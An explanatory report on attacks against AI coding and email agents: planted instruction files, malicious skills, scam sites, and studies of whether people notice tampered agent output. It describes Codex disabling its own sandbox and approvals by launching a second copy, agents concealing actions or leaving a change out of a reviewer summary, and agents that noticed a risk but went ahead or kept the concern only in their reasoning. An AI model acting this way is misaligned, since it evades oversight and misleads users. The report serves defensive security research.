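An instruction file tells an agent about a project in ordinary sentences, such as which tools it uses and how to test it. Programmers keep one in the project folder so that they don't have to repeat themselves. OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and several other agents read a file called AGENTS.md when they start work in a folder, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads a similar file called CLAUDE.md. The file is only text, but if it says to install a package, an agent with access to a command line can run the command that installs it.

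An agent looks for orders in its instruction file, so malicious text there does not have to be disguised as the user's orders, as text hidden in a web page does.

Most malware protections look for programs. Windows and macOS ask users to approve downloaded programs but not plain text files, even when those files are marked as downloaded. Antivirus software looks for harmful code, and an instruction file may contain none because the agent fetches the code later from somewhere else.

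Scanners can miss even a file much closer to code. Google Cloud describes a settings file in a folder labelled as a coding challenge. When someone opened the folder in a programming editor, the file caused an attacker's code to download and run. The antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many security products, missed the file for several days.

### The file in the Downloads folder

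Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* begins with an alert that the company's software had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The agent had started work in the Downloads folder and was following an AGENTS.md file there. The 13 KB file looked like routine engineering guidelines and listed the installation near the end as a step in setting up tools. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, explains that the file's length and dull tone help the attack work, because agents refuse a short request to install the package.

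The researchers then ran the attacker's file, unchanged, on an isolated virtual machine with Codex. Codex added a tool server to its settings, with a start-up command that installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the command.

Codex's sandbox blocked the download, so Codex started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval requests turned off. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the request to do this was in the file, but *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (KIberblick, 2026) quotes Forever as saying that the model wrote the setting itself. If the model did, a scan for requests to turn off protections would not have caught the file.

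Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. In most of them the command only opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package once. The 90% therefore measures how reliably Codex follows the file. That is the more important result, because an attacker can change the package. According to David, the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file used a Mac program to start the installation. It is unclear what the package would have done on a Mac.

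For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md with a request for a small settings change, presented as a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. Each request includes the user's login token, and Forever confirmed that a captured token let the researchers act as the user. The server could also answer in place of Anthropic's model and send the agent commands to run.

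Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts, and the researchers got it to run commands within the same session in about a fifth. KIberblick attributes the failure of the other half to the approval request. But Claude Code also refuses some changes that look wrong, so the request may explain only some of those failures. The results for Codex and Claude Code are not a fair comparison of the two products, because the files and the attackers' aims were different.

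Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer. The full title of Forever's report says that attackers are dropping such files from the web, and the researchers built a page that does so, but they could not establish that it happened in this case. Someone might instead have downloaded the file with a sample project. When the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they showed a download notice, while Brave asked first.

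Running coding agents in the Downloads folder seems to be common. Forever says that about half of its customers do it, and *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions there. Some of those customers are companies, which may be counted even if only one employee does this. Forever also sells monitoring for agents, so it may have an interest in showing that the habit is common. Still, the habit is easy to understand, because an employee who has just downloaded three suppliers' price lists can merge them most quickly by starting an agent in that folder.

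Moving the lists to a subfolder of Downloads would not protect a Claude Code user, because Claude Code also reads instruction files in the folders above the one where it starts. Since September 2026 it has read AGENTS.md wherever there is no CLAUDE.md, so one planted file can reach users of both products.

### Is it a fault to obey the file?

The company Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page. Neither developer commented on the research, but both advise people to start agents in a project's own folder.

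The comparison with browsers supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because a product can work as designed and still need a better design. Browser makers added warnings about known phishing pages instead of leaving the problem to their users, and operating systems began asking before downloaded programs could run.

Codex already follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder the user trusts. But the Downloads folder qualifies once the user has worked there, and the same trust then covers files that arrive later. Forever's case for obeying instruction files assumes that the user checked the file when they first worked in the folder, but they could not have checked a file that a website added afterwards.

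An agent could instead ask the user about an instruction file whenever it is new or has changed since the last session. The main objection is that people would stop reading the question, because colleagues in a busy project update these files often and few users would read 13 KB of guidelines to the end. This objection is weaker for the Downloads folder, where an instruction file is unusual and the user only has to say whether they put it there. Browsers also mark downloaded files with their origin, so an agent could refuse to follow instructions in a file marked as coming from the internet.

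Changes to the agent's own settings need a separate approval, because both of Forever's attacks depended on such changes. The agent should not be able to switch that approval off, as Codex did by starting a second copy of itself.

NVIDIA demonstrated a related attack in which a compromised code library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md instruction file. The instructions made Codex add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI concluded that the attack does not significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised library.

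That answer is reasonable for access to the computer, since the library's code was already running there. It is less convincing for the summary, because a reviewer who relies on the summary gets a false account from the agent. It also does not settle the Downloads case, where the agent can obey the file without any hostile code running first.

### What a malicious tool needs to succeed

Attackers can also put hostile instructions or code in a store and wait for people to install them. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identifies three conditions for such an attack: a user installs the tool, the agent selects it for a task, and the tool's code does something harmful. When the agent calls the tool, the tool gets the agent's access to the user's files, including any saved passwords, so the attacker does not have to break into anything.

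An attacker can make a malicious tool more likely to be installed and used by giving it an appealing name and description, since users read these before installing a tool and agents use them to choose one. An agent may also install the wrong skill after shortening or inventing its name. In the study, commercial models wrote working malicious tools for about one to three cents each.

An agent reads an instruction file in its working folder whatever the task, so the file doesn't have to be installed or selected. A skill usually does. The agent loads the skill's text when a request matches its description, then follows the text and runs any scripts it mentions, so a skill can do harm even if it contains no harmful code.

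### How many skills are malicious?

The most careful count, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), confirmed only 157 of 98,380 skills, or 0.16%, as malicious. The researchers collected the skills from two community stores in January 2026. They searched the scripts and text for 14 warning signs, such as commands that download and run code, and had a language model look for manipulative instructions. They then ran each of the 4,287 resulting candidates in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and monitored its files and network traffic. Two researchers reviewed by hand the 762 that did something suspicious to confirm which were malicious.

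The true number is higher because each run stopped after 60 seconds, and some malware waits longer or checks whether it is being tested. The researchers rechecked 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more in total. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test. A dormant trigger doesn't prove an attack, but if all of those were harmful, the overall share would be about 4%.

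One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, using the same template to imitate a different brand in each, so there were far fewer attackers than skills.

The study found 632 flaws in these skills. Of these, 84.2% were in the text file that describes the skill to the agent and only 8.5% were in scripts, so a scanner that checked only the scripts would have missed most of them. The text often included commands for the agent to run, and only about a third of the flaws were attempts to manipulate the agent or extract its data through instructions.

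In July, the antivirus company ESET (2026) reported a much larger scan. Between March and May, the number of skills it had examined rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000.

ESET seems to define "malicious" more broadly than Liu and colleagues do. It includes tools for attacking other people's networks, which may do exactly what the person who installs them wants. It also includes a video tool whose purpose looked legitimate, but whose developers could have changed its instructions to steal the user's access key. Counts of security flaws are broader still, because they can include honest mistakes. *Technical Report* (2026) found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of skills.

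### Skills that act silently

Some skills direct the agent to hide what it is doing. Liu and colleagues found one that instructed the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of every email without asking or telling the user. A skill for the messaging service Slack prohibited the agent from using the feature for asking its user questions. An employee using the email skill to negotiate with packaging suppliers would see normal messages go out while the attacker received every price offer.

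A person who read these instructions would probably find them suspicious, but an agent may follow them. The instructions can also be very short. One malicious skill copied a legitimate PowerPoint skill almost exactly, but added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script. The script uploaded the user's files to the attacker, and the user still got the presentation.

A silent skill can also change what the agent recommends. Unit 42 found one in the ClawHub store that offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from a website the publisher controlled and use the list's referral links. The publisher earned money from the recommendations, which looked to the user like the agent's own advice.

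The publisher could replace those links at any time, including with links to phishing pages, without the user installing anything new. Unit 42 documented only paid referrals, but it says the website had appeared in earlier campaigns to trick people into pasting commands. A store that checked the skill only at publication could not know what the agent would recommend a month later.

### Skills that ask the user to install something

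Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public stores and sharing sites for *MalSkillBench*, and 86.3% of them falsely claimed to need another program first. That program often had a name that made it look like part of OpenClaw. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection, so the 86.3% figure mostly reflects the methods of a few prolific attackers.

In this kind of attack, the malware can be hosted outside the skill. On 17 May 2026 an account published two skills on ClawHub for users of TradingView, a service for financial charts. Both listed a required set-up step that led to a web page with instructions to paste a command into the Mac's Terminal. The command installed a program that steals data. This is a ClickFix attack with a skill as the lure, and the attacker can change the page or the malware without changing the skill.

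The agent may carry out the step itself, and the user might never see the command. If the agent lacks the necessary access or asks first, it passes the request to the user, who may have no reason to doubt that the task needs one more component.

Some fake prerequisites cause harm before the user gives the agent a task. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) identified 82 hidden malicious skills, including 34 malicious installers. One posed as a coding assistant and told users to download a "driver package". The payload ran during installation, so the attack did not depend on the agent selecting the skill.

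### What have the stores changed?

After reports of malicious skills in February 2026, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal and a tool called ClawScan, and blocking downloads of flagged skills. On 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that had got past the first two scanners between February and May. ClawHub's checks had passed one of the TradingView skills and given no verdict on the other, although their set-up step followed a pattern found in more than 300 earlier malicious skills. Another skill hid its attack in a file with 22 MB of padding, which made it too large for many scanners. The security company JFrog had publicly reported it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, so better scanning alone would not have solved the problem. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind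 them after Unit 42 reported the skills.

VirusTotal detects known attacks well but new ones poorly. It missed all 1,300 of the standalone malicious tools that Hu and colleagues generated, and caught only 4 of 1,300 real tools to which they had added malicious code. Guo and colleagues found that its detection rate could be up to 66 percentage points higher when they tested it only on malicious skills from real stores, and most of those skills belonged to one campaign. VirusTotal can therefore help a store block repeats of that campaign, but a clean result is only weak evidence that no new attack is present.

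Among scanners designed for skills, the best one in Guo's tests caught 98.4% of skills with harmful code but did far worse on those that relied on harmful instructions. Running several scanners together is not practical either, because the combination Hu and colleagues tried flagged more than half of the harmless projects in every category.

Stores remove malicious skills that researchers report. All 157 from Liu's study are gone from the stores' listings, but those stores mostly index code hosted on GitHub, and removing a listing does not delete copies already installed. Attackers can also return quickly. Snyk (2026) describes a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads that ClawHub removed on 3 February. The attacker had a renamed version in the store later that day.

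The available counts do not show that the number of malicious skills has fallen.

| Source | Period in 2026 | Skills examined | Classed as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Snyk, cited by Guo and colleagues | Early in the year | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET, start of scan | March | 60,000 | About 600 | About 1% |
| ESET, end of scan | May | Almost 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |

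The number of malicious skills ESET found rose fivefold, while their share of the skills it examined fell by about two-thirds. The lower share could reflect better screening, but ESET also examined 15 times as many skills, and the new ones may have come from different stores or publishers. The other studies used different stores and definitions, so their figures do not form a trend. In early February, the security company Bitdefender classed about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed as malicious.

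The chance that a user will install a malicious skill depends on which skills people choose, so none of these shares measures it. One malicious skill with thousands of downloads can do more harm than hundreds that nobody installs.

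## Do agents catch malicious content before passing it on?

Agents often catch malicious content before passing it on, but not reliably enough to replace other protections. In a November 2026 test on copies of real scam websites, agents stopped and warned their users in about three-quarters of runs, and did what the scammer wanted in about a fifth. Yet when asked directly whether each site was a scam, the same models recognised nearly all of them.

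An agent that reads everything first could protect its user, but only if it recognises phishing messages and pages, resists instructions hidden in the content, and tells the user when something looks wrong. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an agent that silently archives a phishing email may have recognised the danger, but it has not warned the user. An agent that ignores every hidden command can still recommend a fake shop whose pages contain none.

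### Recognising a scam while doing a job

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on rebuilt versions of 363 reported scam sites, including fake shops, investment schemes and login pages. Agents could use these versions without sending anyone real money, and each site showed a clear warning sign before the agent could pay or hand over data. The researchers gave the models ordinary tasks on these sites, such as booking a rental, and similar tasks on 53 legitimate sites.

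GPT-5.6 Luna completed the harmful step least often, in 11% of runs, followed by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash (both 18%), Kimi K3 (23%), Gemini 3.8 Flash (26%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (35%). All six finished at least 94% of the legitimate tasks, so the safer models were not simply refusing to act. Several are their makers' smaller models, and stronger ones may do better.

The agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent that reached a fake supplier portal would therefore probably not enter the employee's password, but it might still pay a deposit.

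When the researchers asked the models whether each site was legitimate or a scam, instead of giving them a task, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them earlier. The question gives the models a reason to suspect a scam, and some also called up to 9% of the legitimate sites scams. Still, the result shows that the agents could often have recognised the fraud if they had looked for it. Adding one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams, cut the share of harmful runs by 24 percentage points in the three models tested. It also reduced task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

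The agents were worst at warning the user. In 220 of the 492 runs in which a site deceived them, they mentioned a specific risk and then went ahead. One agent noted that a site wanted 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, and then paid it. Agents that voiced a concern usually justified going ahead by saying the user had asked for the task. Others refused, saying that such a request did not cover the site's terms.

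In 164 of those 220 runs, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, so someone reading its written responses would not have known that the agent had noticed anything. An employee who gets a finished booking without a comment will reasonably assume that nothing looked odd.

### Have agents improved since 2025?

Agents have probably become better at catching malicious content, though the tests are too different to show by how much. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On phishing pages, the agents showed an intention to do something risky in 99.2% of runs and completed the risky action in 83.7%. For phishing emails, the figures were 95.8% and 41.0%. Part of the gap between intention and completion arose because these agents often failed at computer tasks, even ordinary ones.

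The 83.7% was high partly because the researchers ran candidate tasks several times and favoured those that often led to risky behaviour. They also counted a run as unsafe if the agent did even one risky thing at any step.

Newer models still give data away. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, a store of invented passwords and personal records. The agent's task was either to log in at a given address or only to sort an inbox that contained a phishing email. All seven models sent data to fake sites in both kinds of task, so a phishing email can start a login that the user never requested. The models leaked less when sorting mail but also left more of the genuine requests undone.

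When the researchers gave the agents the services' real addresses and told them to check each site against these, most models leaked less and also refused fewer genuine logins. This supports giving agents a list of approved supplier portals.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested what happens after an agent spots the trick. Each phishing email concerned a real task for the user, such as paying a bill, and the agent could find the real site's address in its records or in an earlier email. Depending on the model, agents logged in safely at the real site in 0% to 27.7% of cases. An agent that only rejects the fake link protects the password but leaves the bill unpaid, and the user may go back to the email and click.

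### How instructions change what an email agent catches

A company that sets up an email agent writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives with every message. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured how much the prompt's wording matters. Litvak tested 11 models with 10 system prompts on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. Gemini wrote all the emails, but the phishing ones contained real malicious links from public lists. For each email, the agent had to decide whether to follow the link.

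Six of the prompts represented ordinary ways to set up an assistant. These are the averages across all the models.

| What the prompt told the agent | Phishing let through | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the user and err on the side of caution | 7% | 57% |
| Process the inbox efficiently, separating safe links from phishing | 30% | 30% |
| Colleagues routinely share documents, so handle these smoothly | 37% | 32% |
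| Be helpful and avoid blocking routine requests | 40% | 36% |
| Decide whether to click (no other guidance) | 43% | 23% |
| Work quickly for a busy boss and skip excessive checks | 55% | 26% |

None of these would make a usable filter. The cautious prompt blocked more than half of the legitimate mail, and the speed-focused prompt, a natural choice for a productivity tool, let through more than half of the phishing. The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of phishing with the most cautious prompt and 97% with the worst.

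Litvak then wrote more specific prompts. One told the agent to compare the domain in the sender's address with the domain in the link and to treat a mismatch as the main sign of phishing. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate email.

But the test suited this rule unusually well, because the two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails. In real offices, people often send links to Google Docs or Zoom, so the domains don't match. On 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 and Grok 4.1 blocked 89.

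An attacker can also satisfy the rule by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the sender's address and the link. The models caught an average of 43.1% of 73 such emails with this prompt, compared with 84.6% of other phishing emails. Without guidance, they caught 81.2% of the 73. The rule led them to trust matching domains, which the attacker controlled. Litvak reports that 98% of the longer explanations for letting these emails through cited the matching domains, but his breakdown gives 65%. The higher figure may include vaguer phrases such as "no red flags".

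Litvak also argues that specific instructions can harm models that already detect phishing well, because one of them lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate from 94.6% to 75.4%. That comparison leaves out false alarms, and Haiku also blocked 81.2% of legitimate email when it caught 94.6% of phishing. With another of Litvak's specific prompts, it caught 90.9% of phishing and blocked only 7.1% of legitimate email, which is clearly better.

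Another prompt allowed the agent to block an email even when the domains matched, if something else looked wrong. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 76.7% of the 73 emails and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail with the same prompt, so a company cannot safely assume that a prompt that worked on one model will work on another.

Litvak chose fast, cheap models, and newer ones have replaced most of them, so the percentages are dated. Models are probably still sensitive to wording, since a single sentence also changed the behaviour of the much newer models that Wu and colleagues tested.

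### Why most warnings would be false

Email agents have the same problem with false alarms as link checkers, and a test set that is half phishing hides it. As an invented example, suppose an agent checks 10,000 messages, of which 1% are malicious. It catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would be better than almost any filter Litvak measured, but it would still flag 198 harmless messages and only 95 malicious ones.

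| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Five attacks get through, and 198 of the 293 flags (68%) are false. If half the messages were malicious, as in Litvak's test, the same filter would produce 4,750 correct flags and 100 false ones, so only 2% of its flags would be false.

The filter is still useful because it reduces the share of malicious messages from one in 100 to about one in 1,900 among those that pass. The cautious prompt in Litvak's study would be much worse. At its average rates, it would catch 93 of the 100 attacks but block 5,643 harmless messages, about 61 for every attack caught.

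None of these studies ran a conventional mail filter on the same messages, so their results don't show whether agents or filters are better. A mail filter can check whether the sending server had permission to use the sender's domain, while Litvak's agents received only the sender, subject, text and links. In practice, an agent usually reads mail that a filter has already let through, so its value depends on how much malicious mail it catches that the filter missed.

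For websites, Google Safe Browsing, the list of dangerous sites that Chrome checks, offers a rough comparison. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which it flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took an average of 4.5 days to do so. An agent that judges a page by its content doesn't have to wait for anyone to report the site, so it could add a lot of protection if it acted on its suspicions.

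### When the attacker poses as a colleague

Agents seem to be better at judging websites than at judging people. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes four phishing tests on an agent that managed a Gmail inbox of realistic but invented business data. Varonis built the agent on OpenClaw, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and gave it either general or strict instructions. The strict instructions were explicitly designed to detect phishing, according to The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys*.

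In the first test, someone claiming to be Dan, the team lead, emailed from an outside Gmail address about an urgent technical problem and asked for access to a company system. The agent searched the mailbox and sent him cloud keys, database passwords and server logins. In the second, a supposed colleague working from home asked for the week's customer export, and the agent sent a file on 247 business customers. The agent failed both tests even with the strict instructions, which told it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

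The agent did better against more technical tricks. One email offered a $100 gift card through a fake website. With the general instructions, the agent filled in the site's form with made-up details, then recognised the fraud when the site rejected them. With the strict instructions, it refused at once. In the last test, a malicious app requested access through Google's genuine login system. The agent looked up where the app would send its data, found the destination suspicious and stopped.

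Varonis sells data protection and does not say how often it ran each test, but its results suggest a weakness that the website tests could not reveal. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested almost never typed a password into a scam site, whereas the agent Varonis tested emailed a set of passwords to a stranger who used a colleague's name. Only the address in Dan's email had to be technically wrong. An employee might also have found it odd that Dan needed to ask.

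### Security agents that ran the malware

In the clearest case of agents following planted instructions, the agents had been asked to look for security problems. In a 2026 demonstration called Friendly Fire, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, asked coding agents to test the security of a real open-source library. The researchers had added a malicious program to the library, along with documentation that recommended running a security check. When the agents ran the check, it started the malicious program.

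Claude Code and Codex both ran it without asking the user. Both were in a mode where an automatic reviewer approves commands that seem safe and leaves only doubtful ones to a person. The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, but it also worked with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and with GPT-5.5 in Codex.

The planted text read like ordinary advice to programmers and, like the fake human check that fooled the Comet browser, contained no order to ignore the user. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained injected instructions, neither model found them, although a direct question had helped on the scam websites.

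Some agents noticed that something was wrong but ran the program anyway. In some runs, Sonnet 5 saw that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program did not match the source code supposedly used to build it.

AI Now says the attack succeeded "numerous times" but gives no success rate. It concludes that no agent able to run code should read untrusted material, and that isolating the agent is not enough because attackers have escaped such isolation before. Its demonstration did not attempt an escape. Running the agent on a temporary remote machine would still limit what the attacker gained. But the user would also need to doubt the agent's verdict, because if the agent missed the malware and reported no problems, the company could add the library to its software.

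### One attempt or many?

AI companies often publish injection test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The success rate in such a test means little without the number of attempts. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. An attacker who sends the same email to 10,000 people with similar agents could expect about 100 successes.

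Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same text to the same model again may produce the same refusal, in which case the formula overstates the risk. But an attacker who changes the text after each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested this kind of persistence in *AgentPhishing*, using phishing emails that contained no hidden instructions. One model revised a guide to writing such emails, another wrote a batch from it, and the agent under attack decided what to do with each email. The researchers kept a revision only if the agent did worse than before.

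Six agents caught every phishing email from older public collections and obeyed none of them, but four of the six did much worse on revised phishing emails. On a scale where 0 is safe and 1 is complete failure, Qwen3.7-Plus went from 0.12 on the first version of the emails to 0.95 after the revisions. The revisions hardly changed the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The researchers then wrote a general guide based on what had worked and tried it on nine other agents. Four of them caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. The exact percentages are unreliable because the batches were small, apparently about a dozen phishing emails each in some tests. The study also counted an email as detected if the agent only archived or ignored it, so even a perfect score would not mean the agent had warned the user.

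The most effective emails read like the next message in an existing project and politely asked for one missing detail. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every email that used authority and urgency instead. This is consistent with how easily Varonis obtained the customer export, although its fake emergency also worked.

All of these failed attempts took place in a laboratory, but a criminal could also fail out of sight. As with package descriptions, an attacker can practise on the model the victim uses and send only the version that works. The victim's company would see a single email, and the success rate for first attempts would be a poor predictor of whether that email succeeds.

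## Do people notice when their agent hands them something harmful?

People usually don't notice. In the largest experiment so far, people noticed something odd in 14% of tasks in which an attacker had tampered with their agent, and in only 9% when their sole warning was a notice at the start. The experiment doesn't show whether the same people would have done better without an agent. Evidence from workplaces suggests that people also review a smaller share of work as agents produce more. At one software company, the share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

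### An experiment with tampered agents

Li and colleagues, who coined the term agent-mediated deception, ran the experiment with 303 people and published it in February 2026. They built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), where participants did office tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. They recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. About 89% had a degree, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and half used language models every day.

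Each participant did three of nine tasks. In five of the tasks, the attacker had hidden instructions in something the agent read. One set was in a job applicant's CV, and another made the agent miscalculate a patient's score on a depression questionnaire. In three others, the attack corrupted the agent's memory. For example, a programming agent consulted a planted guide and recommended a malicious package, and a secretarial agent copied a note about heart surgery into a flight booking. In the ninth task, the attacker had changed the description of a ride-booking tool so that the agent added $10 to a competitor's fare.

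The attacks worked in almost 99% of test runs with GPT-4o, so nearly every participant received tampered output. The malicious package most closely matches the script in the supplier example. Some other attacks, such as the flight booking, leaked the user's information without giving them anything harmful.

To measure noticing, the researchers asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Participants could answer yes, no or unsure, and those who answered yes or unsure then described what they had seen.

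### What the 8.6% and the 2.7% count

The paper's abstract reports that 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, while its introduction reports that 2.7% correctly identified them. The 8.6% includes everyone who answered "yes" or "unsure", while the 2.7% includes only those who also described the attack correctly. Both figures come from the group with the weakest warning, a single notice at the start.

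The 8.6% also seems to be a share of tasks, although the abstract presents it as a share of people. The paper's tables put 183 people in this group, and no whole number out of 183 gives 8.6%. But those 183 people did 549 tasks, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. The same arithmetic gives 128 of 909 tasks for all groups together, which matches the paper's overall rate of 14.1%. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack.

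Neither figure is quite what a security team would want. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how many people would also have answered "unsure" about an untampered agent. The 2.7% figure avoids that problem but is too strict a measure, because someone who rejects a strange ranking of job applicants is protected even if they never guess that a CV contained hidden text.

It is also unclear when participants were asked the question. Li and colleagues describe it in one place as a measure taken during the tasks and in another as part of a survey after all three. After the question, the sample form for the cover-letter task reveals the attack and asks how serious it was. If participants filled in such a form after each task, the first would have alerted them to the possibility of attacks in the next two tasks. If they filled in all the forms at the end, some may have forgotten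 what they noticed.

### Trust, confidence and expertise

Before the tasks, 97.0% of participants said they trusted AI systems to complete tasks accurately, though that includes people who chose "moderately", the middle of five options. 75.3% felt confident that they could spot problems in AI output, but their confidence had no visible effect on how many attacks they noticed. Less confident people noticed 8.9% of attacks and more confident people noticed 8.0%.

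Li and colleagues also conclude that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Participants rated the attack on the medical agent as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of those attacks. But they gave this rating after the researchers had revealed the attack, so it doesn't show what they thought of the risk while working.

Technical expertise gave no visible protection. In the group with the weakest warning, IT and coding professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks and everyone else noticed 9.6%. Li and colleagues claim that experts did worse, and suggest that they judge the quality of what an agent produces and take for granted that the agent worked properly. That may be true, but the gap is small enough to be chance. In the task with the malicious package, none of the professionals noticed the attack, compared with 8.1% of the others, which appears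 to be 3 people out of 37.

### Why delegation may lower people's guard

Li and colleagues attribute the low rates to a delegation mindset, in which people check whether the job is done but no longer check whether the content is safe. This adds to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check them too little, which researchers described decades before language models. An agent's fluent, confident answers probably strengthen that bias.

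From participants' comments, the researchers identified six patterns that lead people to miss an attack.

| Pattern | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Task-focused tunnelling | Concentrates on finishing the job and has no attention left for security |
| Partial verification | Checks the first few results and trusts the rest |
| Utility override | Accepts a known risk because the agent is so useful |
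| Transparency preference | Takes a security warning as a sign of a well-made system |
| Algorithmic adherence | Assumes that an agent that performs well is also safe |
| Vigilance degradation | Checks less after each good experience |

An employee relies on partial verification when they open the first supplier's price list, find that it matches the agent's spreadsheet and skip the other two. Most people who use agents will recognise this habit. It is often reasonable, because checking everything would cancel out the time the agent saves.

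The researchers also argue that the patterns reinforce one another in a predictable order, until people hand over their judgement entirely. A single 40-minute session can't show that, or that trust causes people to miss attacks. Participants with the least trust in the agent's output noticed 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for the others. But participants rated their trust on the same form they used to report anything odd, so noticing an attack may have lowered their trust. One of the paper's analyses links lower trust before the experiment to noticing attacks, but another finds no effect.

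### Which warnings helped?

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The percentages below are from the paper, and the task counts are calculated from three tasks per person.

| Warning | People | Tasks in which they noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 183 | 47 of 549 (8.6%) |
| A small reminder with every answer | 60 | 36 of 180 (20.0%) |
| A pop-up alert when the output was suspicious | 60 | 45 of 180 (25.0%) |

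Only 24% of the people who got the notice at the start remembered seeing it. A pop-up that stopped participants' work until they acknowledged it raised the share of attacks that people described correctly from 2.7% to 17.2%.

The difference between the two stronger warnings is small and could be chance, so the evidence that a warning should appear during the work is better than the evidence that it has to interrupt the work. The paper also reports group sizes inconsistently. Its text describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but the overall rate of 14.1% matches only the sizes in its table. If the groups were as unequal as the table shows, something other than the warnings may have differed between them.

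Warnings helped most when people could easily check the problem. With the pop-up, the share who noticed something rose from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task and from 6.3% to 40% in the cover-letter task, but reached only 15% in the travel and email tasks. These figures are rough because the pop-up group had only about 20 people per task. Still, ease of checking is a sensible explanation, since a user can spot an odd spelling in a letter at a glance but has to look elsewhere to check a fare. A warning about a supplier's login link would therefore help more if it showed the address on file next to the new one.

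Even with an alert at the right moment, people reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of tasks. An alert in a deployed system would work less well, because its detector would miss some attacks and flag some harmless content. Participants who missed an attack despite one of the stronger warnings often trusted agents more afterwards, and some said the alerts made the system seem safer.

### Would people have done better without the agent?

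HAT-Lab can't show how delegation affects whether people notice misleading content, because no group received the same content directly. To measure this, the study could have had half of the participants read the CVs themselves, with a false qualification in plain sight, and the other half read an agent's ranking based on them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) made a similar comparison for manipulative web pages. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent. The study did not cover malicious files or code.

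The stakes were also artificial. Participants earned €9 an hour and had no real patient, employer or bank account to protect, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But knowing they were in a study and having seen at least one warning about AI risks may have made them more careful. All of them rated the tasks as at least moderately realistic, though that doesn't show the outcomes mattered to them.

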